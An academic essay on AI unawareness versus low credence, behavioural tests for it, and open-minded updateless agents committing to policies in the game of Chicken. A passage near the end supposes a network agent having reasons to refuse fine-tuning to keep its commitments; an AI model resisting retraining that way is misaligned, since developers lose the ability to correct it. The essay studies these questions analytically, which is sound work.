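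If we say only that a network's answers are poor, as the sceptic does, an engineer can't tell from that how to improve them. Sometimes adding evidence to the input will help, sometimes merely mentioning the neglected possibility will be enough, and sometimes only changing the weights will work.

### Credences in things nobody has considered

The sceptic can get a better argument from Mahtani (2020), one of the philosophers de Canson mentions. Her paper, *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, is about people and begins with two cases.

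In one example, you are staying at the flat that your friend Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. You hear singing from the shower, and give a credence of 0.5 each to Bob and the landlord. Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, so your credence that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. You would probably lower your credences in Bob and the landlord equally, say to 0.4 each, and give the other tenant 0.2, which would raise your credence that the singer is a tenant to 0.6.

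In the other case, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you think the tails side always shows a lion. Your credence is 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails, and so 0.5 in the lion. You then become aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. This time you should leave heads and tails at 0.5, and take the credence for Stonehenge from the lion alone.

Your credences in the two cases had the same pattern before your awareness grew. Reverse Bayesianism calculates your new credences from the old ratios, so it can't treat the cases differently. It gives the new possibility zero credence in both. In the flat case, it does so by keeping both "tenant" and "Bob" as likely as the landlord. Steele and Stefánsson's restricted version fixes the ratio between two possibilities only if the new one is irrelevant to how they compare, for instance because it excludes both. The restricted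 version gives the right answer for the flat. But for the coin, it keeps heads as likely as the lion, which makes a fair coin more likely to land tails than heads.

Mahtani concludes that you must have had some attitude to the things you hadn't considered, as well as credences in the things you had. She also argues for this from surprise. Suppose that you run the kitchen tap, and an unfamiliar voice from the shower complains that tenants have rights. You will be mildly surprised if this is your first visit to what looks like shared accommodation, but astonished if you have often stayed there and took it to be a cosy home for two. You hadn't thought of another tenant in either case, so the difference must come from some attitude you already had.

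Whether that attitude was a credence depends on what credences are. You had no credence if credences are conscious degrees of conviction, but you had one if they are dispositions to bet and you would have accepted some bets on another tenant and refused others. Mahtani also describes a broader view, on which people have whatever credences best explain their actual and possible behaviour, even in propositions they could never bring to mind. *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) gives a dispositional account of attitudes in general, from believing something to hating jazz. On views like these, a system can have a credence in something it never considers, so many apparent cases of unawareness are not cases of unawareness at all. Mahtani doesn't insist on this conclusion, and allows that the attitude may be something other than a credence.

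The betting version has a weakness. Offering you a bet on another tenant tells you there might be one, so your answer may show what you think after hearing the idea rather than what you thought before.

The broader version suits a network better, since it doesn't depend on anyone offering a bet. On this version, the network has only the credences that help to explain its behaviour, so having an answer for every input doesn't give it credences about everything. If the Chicken network's forecast is 1 percent whatever the record shows, the best explanation is that the network ignores the record, and a credence in always-daring counterparts would explain nothing further. So on the dispositional view, the network has that credence only if its forecasts change with the record in the way the credence would produce.

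Mahtani doesn't try to explain radically new concepts or apply her account to childhood learning. A network in training seems closer to a child than to a houseguest, so the account is more useful for networks that have finished training.

### What a forecast has already priced in

The forecaster whose base rate included natural disasters had a disposition of the kind that Mahtani describes. She had priced in disasters without ever thinking of them. To see whether the Chicken network's 1 percent could price in the always-daring counterpart in the same way, suppose that its developers train two new copies whose input includes the counterpart's record. They train copy C against a population in which one counterpart in 100 always dares and the rest are best-responders. They train copy D against best-responders who each make a mistake in one game in 100, and dare when they meant to swerve. If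 both copies learn their populations perfectly, they will forecast these chances of a dare when Alice's policy is to dare back:

| Record of earlier games against that policy | Copy C | Copy D |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| One swerve | 0% | 1% |
| One dare | 100% | 1% |
| Three dares | 100% | 1% |

Before the first game, both copies predict a 1 percent chance that Alice's counterpart will dare. That figure is right if she faces a population like copy C's, so both copies account for the always-daring counterpart in that forecast. After one dare, copy C predicts another with certainty, while copy D treats the dare as a mistake. In copy C the 1 percent came from counterparts who always dare, and in copy D it came from a rate of mistakes. The original network trained only on best-responders who never made mistakes, so its 1 percent isn't based on any observed dares and would match the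 true frequency only by luck.

A forecaster who uses a base rate to estimate whether a government will fall may be in copy D's position. Her estimate is good enough until there is an earthquake, after which it isn't useful unless she also knows that governments fall more often after earthquakes. So when we say that a system has implicitly accounted for a possibility, we need to specify for which forecasts.

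### Strings, propositions and distinctions

With language models, the sceptic has a further argument. A typical model turns the score ℓ_v of each token v into a probability using a formula called softmax:

p_v = e^(ℓ_v) / Σ_u e^(ℓ_u)

The sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. An exponential is always positive, so every token has some probability after every text. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so every string has some probability. This is true even before training. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would give any particular string of ten tokens a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷, whether the string was a sentence about drivers who always dare or a claim from special relativity. Rounding can turn some of these probabilities into exact zeros, and so can the common practice of never sampling the least likely tokens,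 but it would be odd if a model's awareness depended on either.

If a model's possibilities are strings, training never adds one, which is a reason not to treat strings as possibilities. Someone hitting keys at random has some chance of typing a claim from relativity, but nobody would say they had conceived of it. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) distinguishes the probability of a string from the probability of the event it describes. "Heads" and "The coin landed on Heads" can report the same event, but a model may give them different probabilities because people use one phrase more often than the other.

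Theories of unawareness usually deal in propositions, each of which covers all the strings that mean the same thing. We can't find a model's credence in a proposition by adding up the probabilities of those strings, because these include the chance of the sentence appearing in a novel, a joke or a list of common mistakes. We would have to look at how the model answers and chooses across many situations, as the as-if view recommends, and several descriptions of the model may fit what we find.

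A better approach is to define a network's possibilities by the distinctions it draws, so that each possibility is a group of situations it treats alike. The network would gain a possibility when it began to separate situations it used to group together, which is how de Canson describes awareness growth in people. These possibilities can be missing at first and appear later, so the claim that training adds some is no longer trivially false.

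This approach has difficulties too. Different inputs nearly always produce slightly different activations, so on a strict reading even an untrained network separates almost everything. A sensible standard is to count a difference only if the rest of the network uses it for at least one output. The distinctions also have no labels, so to say that a network has become aware of counterparts who always dare, an observer has to match an internal distinction to that proposition by checking which records fall on each side.

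The sceptic is right about strings, but they were a poor candidate. How much the dispute matters depends on what one wants to do with the network. The as-if view is enough for predicting what a frozen network will do in familiar situations. The state the realist describes is worth looking for when correcting the network, because copies A and B need different remedies.

### Machines with a list that grows

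Some artificial agents keep an explicit list of possibilities. The agent that Innes and Lascarides described in 2019 starts with a list of variables and a list of actions, either of which may be incomplete. It can't observe a variable or take an action that isn't listed. For example, an agent that prescribes a drug may not know of a gene that makes the drug harmful.

An expert watches the agent and gives advice only if enough time has passed since the last advice, the agent is doing badly enough, and a better action exists. The expert says that a certain action would have been better in the last step, and if that action is new to the agent, the agent adds it to its list of actions. The expert doesn't explain which variables made the action better, since the agent may not know of them and a full explanation could be very long. The agent therefore records only that the action is better in some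 situation that looks like this one. This remains true if the agent later discovers a variable it had been missing. The agent also keeps what it learned before each discovery, and in the experiments this made it learn faster.

Innes and Lascarides considered giving the agent infinitely many unnamed hidden states instead, so that it would never need a longer list. They rejected this partly because such models had no way to handle a newly discovered action, and partly because the hidden states have no explicit meaning, so the agent would struggle to justify its decisions or ask an expert for help. The unlabelled features of a neural network have the same drawback.

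Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, describe an agent that needs no expert. They define its awareness as the set of states for which it has estimates of the future reward from each action. The set of actions never changes. If the agent reaches an unknown state, it takes the action with the highest average estimate across the known states. At the end of the episode, it adds the new state, with these averages as its starting estimates. For example, if an action has estimates of 2, 4 and 6 in three known states, its estimate in a fourth starts at 4.

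Zhu and colleagues prove that the reward this agent loses by not following the best policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes, at a rate comparable to that of the best methods for agents that know every state from the start. The proof needs a condition they call the homeland condition, which is that an unknown state is very probably worth no more than the average known one. The learning method relies on estimates that are at least as high as the true values, and without this condition the average, which the agent uses as its estimate for an unknown state, might be too low. The condition places no limit on how bad an unknown state can be. The agent would give a crash an average value and correct it after crashing, which is acceptable only if it can start again. They also say that nobody had proposed a practical way to train an agent to handle unknown unknowns, which overlooks the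 work of Innes and Lascarides.

In *Unintended Consequences*, the agent's list consists of causal models, which specify how some variables affect others. The agent gives each model a probability, and many may have zero. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø add a conditional probability system, which gives the agent a backup distribution for every case in which the evidence rules out everything she believed, so she never has to divide by zero when she updates. Suppose Alice is certain that her counterpart is a best-responder. Her backup distribution in case she is wrong might give 0.6 to a counterpart who always dares and 0.4 to one who tosses a coin. If she then sees a dare, she multiplies 0.6 by 1 and 0.4 by a half, and rescales the results to 0.75 and 0.25. In this theory, the analyst writes down the full set of models in advance, so Alice's awareness grows only in the sense that she starts to take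 seriously some models she had ignored.

Halpern and his co-authors also show how an agent can fail to learn forever. In their example, a tribe performs a ritual every morning to make the sun rise. They never skip it, so they never see any evidence against it. In another example, a colonial governor pays a bounty for dead cobras, and people start to breed them. He can't explain why the number of cobras rises, so he has to revise his beliefs. Alice would be like the tribe if her policy were always to swerve when dared, because she would never find out which type of counterpart she was facing.

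An agent can have a disposition towards a possibility that it does not list. The agent of Zhu and colleagues has no table entry for an unknown state, but it still has a definite way of choosing an action there. On Mahtani's broadest view, one might say that it expects unknown states to be like the average known state.

### Tests that use only behaviour

A neural network has no explicit list of the possibilities it is aware of, so an observer who can't interpret its activations has to test its behaviour. Nobody appears to have published a test designed to distinguish whether a language model is unaware of a possibility or gives it low credence. The designs below are therefore proposals, though there are experiments on related questions.

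One design follows Franke and de Jager's observation that a bare mention should matter to someone who has overlooked a possibility, but not to someone who has dismissed it:

1. Describe a game of Chicken to a language model in ordinary text, and record its choice of policy many times.
2. Add a sentence that mentions drivers who never swerve, without any reason to think that they are common.
3. Replace that sentence with an equally long one about something irrelevant.
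4. Replace it again with one about a possibility that the model had already raised without prompting.

If the model had overlooked drivers who never swerve, its choices should change more in step 2 than in steps 3 and 4. Because a helpful speaker's mention of a possibility is itself evidence for it, the text could say that a computer picked the sentence at random from a long list of likely and unlikely possibilities.

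The controls matter because language models react to many things that should make no difference. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a model gave the faces of a fair die nearly equal probabilities, but that these changed severely when the prompt mentioned an earlier, independent roll. Mentioning the roll presumably didn't make the model aware of any new possibility. People have a similar weakness. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a well-established finding that people judge an event more probable when someone spells out the ways it could happen.

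A model may also fail to react to a mention that should change its behaviour. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put complete solutions to tasks where language-model agents would come across them, and counted how often the agents saw a solution and how often they opened or used it. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents saw the solution in about 80 percent of runs and used it in 37 to 50 percent. In 97.5 percent of runs on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps, the model gpt-oss-120b saw documentation for a command that returned the full solution, but it called the command in only 0.5 percent. A larger reasoning budget raised that model's use of solutions from 11 to 37 percent on Terminal-Bench, but hardly helped on AppWorld.

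Engländer and colleagues conclude that the agents lack curiosity about their environment. The counts alone can't show whether an agent failed to take in the information or noticed it and didn't use it, perhaps because that would have seemed like cheating. The documentation was much stronger than a bare mention, and it usually had no effect. So a model's lack of reaction to the sentence about drivers who never swerve doesn't show that it had already considered them.

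Another design uses reverse Bayesianism. One could measure a network's odds between two old possibilities, fine-tune it on data that introduce a new one, and check whether the odds have changed. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) states the rule for a closely related case, in which someone samples a kind of object they have never seen. But this test can't settle much:

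- Ordinary conditioning also preserves the ratio between two hypotheses if they fit the evidence equally well. So stable odds are what one would expect if the network had given the new possibility a low credence all along.
- Mahtani's examples, and those of Steele and Stefánsson, show that awareness growth can quite properly change the odds.
- As *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) points out, beliefs measured after awareness has grown also reflect ordinary updating, and fine-tuning data will nearly always contain some evidence about the old possibilities.

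The odds are also unstable in models whose weights don't change. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tests Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option on a list. Each time an option was added that was neither the right answer nor its strongest rival, the odds between those two changed. The typical systematic shift was 0.20 to 0.52 nats, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.2 to 1.7. The odds shifted even when the new option received at most 0.1 percent of the probability. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), which repeats the test on an open model, reports that the shift in a hosted model grew with the logarithm of the number of options. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) illustrates a similar effect with a survey question about the importance of family. Removing the answer "not at all important", which attracted very little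 probability, might change the odds of "very important" over "not very important" from 12:1 to 5:1.

An experimenter could avoid lists by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option. Rajput and colleagues found that this removed the effect in Jev, but Jev then chose the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often.

A better test may be to measure how fast a network learns, because its starting credence predicts how fast it should. Suppose the Chicken network starts with a 1 percent credence that its counterpart always dares, and expects any other counterpart to dare by mistake in one game in 100. A dare is then 100 times as likely from the always-daring type as from the rest. After one dare, the network's credence in that type should rise to about 50 percent, and after two, to about 99 percent. A forecast that stays near 1 percent after twenty dares doesn't fit that starting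 credence.

The network might be slow to learn from records of any kind, so the experimenter should check how quickly it learns about types that were common in its training. With a language model, the experimenter can put the record in the prompt instead of changing the weights. Slow learning could also mean that the model started with an extremely low credence. From 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, for example, it would take about 150 dares to bring the credence up to a half. The mention test can help, since a bare mention shouldn't affect a model that has considered the possibility and gives it a credence of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If a model learns slowly about one type of counterpart, learns quickly about the others, and speeds up once someone mentions the neglected type, unawareness would be a better description than low credence.

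## What the answer changes for an agent that commits to a policy

A forecaster who gives a possibility too little credence will usually correct the error as evidence comes in, whether she had overlooked the possibility or dismissed it. The difference between overlooking and dismissing matters more for an agent that commits to a policy and refuses to reconsider when evidence arrives. Macé and colleagues propose that such an agent should reconsider when its awareness grows. Anyone who builds one from a neural network therefore has to decide which changes in the network count as awareness growth.

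### Acting from an earlier standpoint

In Macé and colleagues' game of Chicken, Alice gets 0 if she dares and her counterpart swerves, −1 if she swerves and it dares, and −10 if they crash. An agent that treats its counterpart's dare as fixed will swerve and get −1. But if Alice's counterpart is a best-responder and foresees that she would dare back, it swerves, and she gets 0 without having to carry out her threat.

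An updateless agent follows the policy it judges best from an earlier standpoint, even after learning more. Macé and colleagues call this standpoint "time 0". An updateful agent chooses the best action given everything it has learned so far. An updateless agent can still react to what it sees, since "swerve if the counterpart dares" is a policy. But it judges policies using the weight each possible world had at time 0.

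Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) uses another standard example (UDT is updateless decision theory). A being called Omega flips a coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega simulates what you would have done after tails, and gives you $10,000 if you would have paid. Before the flip, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After tails, paying loses you $100 and gains you nothing, but an updateless agent pays anyway.

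In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences can get caught in a race to commit as soon as possible, and that committing too soon can be disastrous.

Suppose that Alice has thought of the crazy type, which dares whatever her policy is, and gives it a probability of p at time 0. The choice is between always daring and swerving only when dared:

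value of always daring = (1 − p) × 0 + p × (−10) = −10p

value of swerving when dared = −1

The second value doesn't depend on p, because both types of counterpart will dare if she would swerve. The two policies are equally good when p is 1/10.

| p | Always dare | Swerve when dared | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.5 | −1 | Always dare |
| 0.2 | −2 | −1 | Swerve when dared |

When p is 0.05, an updateless Alice dares back even after the counterpart has dared. She can work out that only the crazy type would dare against her policy, so she knows she is about to crash. She still dares because the policy was better at time 0.

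### When the prior leaves out a possibility

If Alice has never thought of the crazy type, she values the policy of always daring at exactly 0. When the counterpart then dares, Macé and colleagues assume that the crazy type occurs to her, though they note that she might instead suspect her senses deceived her.

A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the new possibility and sticks to its plan. This makes it consistent over time, but it still judges the plan by a prior that leaves out something important. The plan may also become impossible to follow, for instance if the agent discovers a rule that forbids its next move.

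An open-minded updateless agent revises its prior to the one it now thinks it should have had at time 0 over its longer list of possibilities. It then switches to the policy that is best under this prior, among those that fit what it has already done. Macé and colleagues deliberately leave open how an agent should set the prior. If Alice treated every type on her list as equally likely, she would give the crazy type a probability of 1/2. Always daring would then be worth −5, so she would swerve. They call this example unrealistic and suggest that she might instead consider what evolutionary processes could have produced her counterpart. Reverse Bayesianism wouldn't tell her which prior to use, because it leaves the new possibility's probability open.

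The revised prior consists of the probabilities Alice's principles assign at time 0, without updating on the dare. If they give the crazy type 0.05, she should still dare back, even though the dare is overwhelming evidence that she faces that type. If they give it 0.2, she should swerve. The dare can change her list of possibilities, but she must not treat it as evidence about which of them is true. The proposal therefore relies on a clear distinction between becoming aware of a possibility and learning evidence about it.

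### An opponent who makes Alice aware

Suppose the revised prior gives the crazy type a probability of 0.2, and a best-responder can predict that Alice is open-minded. It expects her to dare if it swerves, because the crazy type never occurs to her, and to swerve if it dares, because she then thinks of that type. So it dares, and profits by making her aware of a type it doesn't belong to.

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if some adversary's best policy is to increase the agent's awareness, and the agent's revised policy then does worse against that adversary than its old one would have done. Here the old policy would have got 0 against the best-responder, and the revised policy gets −1:

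| Alice's policy | Against a best-responder (probability 0.8) | Against the crazy type (probability 0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare even after becoming aware | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| Swerve after becoming aware | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If Alice revises her policy, she loses 1 against the best-responder and gains 9 against the crazy type. Weighted by the probabilities, that is a loss of 0.8 and a gain of 1.8, so her expected payoff rises by 1.

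A second version of open-mindedness avoids exploitation. The agent revises its policy unless doing so would make it exploitable, in which case it sticks to what it found acceptable before its awareness grew. In this game it always dares, which by its revised prior is worth −2 instead of −1. So an agent can't always be unexploitable and also choose the policy that is best by its revised prior. Macé and colleagues prefer choosing the best policy. They argue that if Alice endorses her revised prior and won't accept a policy that is worse by that prior, she has to accept that some opponents will sometimes profit.

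### Replies from critics

Several readers objected in the comments when Macé and colleagues posted their proposal online. One, called Dagon, said that in the standard game any way of revoking a commitment gives up value, because a counterpart who knows that Alice might back down has a reason to dare. Dagon thought Alice should allow for her model being wrong when she first sets her probabilities, then use them to decide whether to commit.

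Macé and colleagues agreed that Alice should include a catch-all, and that it might prevent some bad commitments. But she would still have to decide what to do once the crazy type occurred to her. They also pointed out that a "crazy" counterpart needn't be irrational. In a more realistic negotiation, it might have committed itself because of a principle of fairness that Alice had never thought of.

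Kokotajlo objected that the race to commit would start again. If open-minded agents revise their priors when others do something unexpected, everyone has a reason to commit early to some strange threat, so that others will become aware of it and give in. The reply was that Alice is no worse off than a fully aware agent, because she would also have swerved if she had been aware of the crazy type from the beginning and had the same prior. On this view, awareness growth only gives opponents a reason to tell you things you would have wanted to know at the outset. Kokotajlo allowed that a reconstructed prior might be harder to manipulate than a posterior, because a threat the agent had already considered would change only the posterior, but he didn't think this would solve the whole problem.

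The reply seems too optimistic, because opponents can choose which possibilities to mention. Suppose that there are 20 types of counterpart, that Alice would treat them as equally likely if she knew them all, and that 19 of them would swerve if she always dared. If she were fully aware, she would give the crazy type probability 1/20 and always dare, for an expected value of −0.5. If an opponent makes her aware of only the crazy type, she has two types on her list, gives each probability 1/2, and swerves, for −1. She has become more aware but has chosen a policy she would reject if she were fully aware. A better rule for setting priors might avoid this mistake, but it would have to give sensible answers for incomplete lists that an opponent chose.

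### Deciding which prior to trust

Macé and colleagues start from a prior that leaves out some possibilities, whereas Demski starts from one that includes too many. Agents need broad priors to learn, and a broad prior will contain strange possibilities.

Suppose an agent's prior assigns a 50 percent chance to living in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is updateful. The agent actually lives on Earth, where Omega asks it for $100 after a coin lands tails. If the lizards' reward is large enough, the best policy at time 0 is to refuse Omega. The agent will keep refusing no matter how much evidence it has that it lives on Earth, because it never lowers the weight it gives to Lizard World.

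One commenter replied that updateful agents have the same problem, since they might believe in a god who rewards people after death for not eating apples. Demski answered that an updateful agent's credence in such a god can fall as evidence comes in, while an updateless agent's weight for Lizard World is fixed.

Demski's solution treats the choice of prior as something an agent can learn about. Suppose people want to build an AI with their own prior and have narrowed it down to two candidates. They can't tell which is right, but the AI will be able to. They would want the AI to find out and act on the answer, instead of giving both candidates equal weight forever. Demski thinks people are in a similar position, because they are still working out which prior they endorse. An agent should therefore revise its prior as it learns more about which prior is correct, even if it is updateless about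 other things, such as how a fair coin landed.

The commenter cousin_it thought that ordinary UDT could already handle the two candidates, since "find out, then act on the answer" is itself a policy. Demski tested this idea with an AI that doesn't know whether it should value puppies or rainbows. Each has a 0.5 probability of being right, and the AI will get evidence about which one is. Puppies are worth 90 if puppies are what matters, and rainbows are worth 100 if rainbows are.

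| Policy | Each hypothesis values only its own world | Each hypothesis values both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whichever the evidence favours | 95 | 95 |

In the first column, the best policy is to follow the evidence, so cousin_it is right. In the second, the value under each hypothesis also depends on what the AI makes in the world where the other hypothesis is true. The best policy is then to always make rainbows, whatever the evidence. Demski calls these hypotheses nosy neighbours and thinks they are hard to keep out of a broad prior.

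Another critic argued that nobody can know in advance which updates are safe, since someone might punish an agent for updating even on which beliefs it endorses. Demski was willing to assume this away in order to get clean results, and thought that an agent could at least compromise. Suppose that Omega will ask for $100 up to five times, always about the same coin, and that the agent starts with $500. If the agent maximises the product of its final wealth in the two possible worlds, as one theory of bargaining recommends, it should pay twice:

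(500 + 2 × 10,000) × (500 − 2 × 100) = 20,500 × 300 = 6,150,000

Paying three times gives 6,100,000, and paying all five times gives zero. Demski offers this only as a toy calculation, and no working theory of this kind exists yet.

In 2024 Demski knew of no theorem showing that an updateless agent would choose to remain updateless. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results about when agents, including several kinds of updateless agent, keep their properties over time.

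### Putting a network in Alice's place

Suppose a simple program plays Chicken in Alice's place. It uses the Chicken network to estimate how likely the counterpart is to dare against a policy of always daring, and commits to that policy if the estimate is below 10 percent. A best-responder would never dare against that policy, so the estimate is in effect the network's probability for the crazy type. (Macé and colleagues also count a counterpart that dares by mistake as crazy.) The network outputs 1 percent, always daring seems to be worth −0.1, and the program commits, but the counterpart then dares.

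To apply the proposal, the program needs a moment at which awareness grew, an earlier standpoint for judging policies, and a prior over the new set of possibilities. How well a network can supply these depends on what we count as growth in awareness.

Suppose first that only a change in the weights counts as becoming aware of a new possibility. The developers fine-tune the network on games that include always-daring counterparts. The network's awareness then grows at some point during the training run, and the developers decide when that run happens. Keeping the old checkpoint seems an easy way to recover the earlier standpoint, though that checkpoint still gives the closed-minded answer of 1 percent.

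The new checkpoint can forecast the crazy type, but the probability it assigns depends on the games it trained on. If one game in 20 was against an always-daring counterpart, a well-trained network with no record of its counterpart should assign about 5 percent, and the program will keep daring. If it was one game in five, the network should assign about 20 percent, and the program will swerve. The developers may have chosen the proportion only because it made training efficient. The prior that the agent should have had at time 0 is in neither checkpoint. Someone has to choose it, either directly or through the mix of games, so anyone who can influence the training data can also influence the commitment.

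A network agent might also have reasons to refuse fine-tuning. Macé and colleagues list conditions under which an open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded. One is that it expects open-mindedness to lead it to beliefs it doesn't now endorse. Fine-tuning could easily lead to such beliefs, since it can damage old features. Another is that other agents can simulate a closed-minded policy more easily, which makes it a more effective commitment. Frozen weights suit this well, because anyone with a copy can run them.

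The network may have encoded the crazy type at time 0 without using it in its forecast. If the forecast later begins to depend on that encoding, it is hard to say when the network became aware of the type. The circle models of Park and colleagues, for example, responded to exaggerated requests well before they responded to ordinary ones. Suppose a network committed to a policy between two such points. If it was already aware of the possibility, the later change is ordinary learning, and an updateless agent should ignore it and go on daring. If it wasn't, the agent should revise its prior and may have to swerve.

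Against a crazy counterpart, these choices lead to −10 and −1. This is a problem for the as-if view of unawareness, because two descriptions that fit a network's behaviour equally well could now support opposite recommendations.

Researchers could try to reconstruct the missing prior by strengthening the feature in the old network, leaving out any record of dares, and reading its forecast. But the forecast would probably depend on how much they strengthened the feature, and they have no independent way to choose the right amount.

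A frozen language model offers a better method. One can describe the game to it, mention drivers who never swerve, leave out this counterpart's past actions, and ask for a probability. The model's input then includes the new possibility without the evidence, which is close to what Macé and colleagues ask for. The answer may still vary with the wording, and the model may treat the mention as evidence. The counterpart may also raise the possibility itself, which it could do in one sentence of a written negotiation without having to dare.

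**A logical update.** Suppose the network gave the crazy type a credence of 1 percent from the start, and longer reasoning leads it to think that 20 percent would have been right. It has conceived of nothing new, so the proposal as first defined gives it no reason to revise. Both closed-minded and open-minded agents would keep daring.

Oddly, this means an agent that had never thought of the crazy type does better than one that had thought of it but badly underestimated its probability, because the first can revise its prior and swerve while the second must crash.

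Macé and colleagues set logical uncertainty aside, but say that agents should plausibly be able to revisit their commitments when they discover better principles for setting priors. In a comment on Demski's post, one of them described such reflection as a second way to revise a prior, alongside becoming aware of new possibilities. Reflection of this kind would let the careless agent swerve. But it also makes it harder to say what an updateless agent is still committed to, since an agent that wants to back down can usually find a principle that would have given the threat more weight.

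Kokotajlo doubted that empirical evidence and a priori reasoning are so distinct. They are especially hard to separate in a frozen language model, because both reach the model as text earlier in its input. If the model sees three dares, reasons for several pages and concludes that it should always have given such counterparts a prior probability of 20 percent, the dares may have shaped that conclusion. A developer could check by removing the record of the dares and asking the model many times to reason about its prior again. If it rarely arrives at 20 percent, the original conclusion was probably a response to the evidence, and an updateless agent should ignore it.
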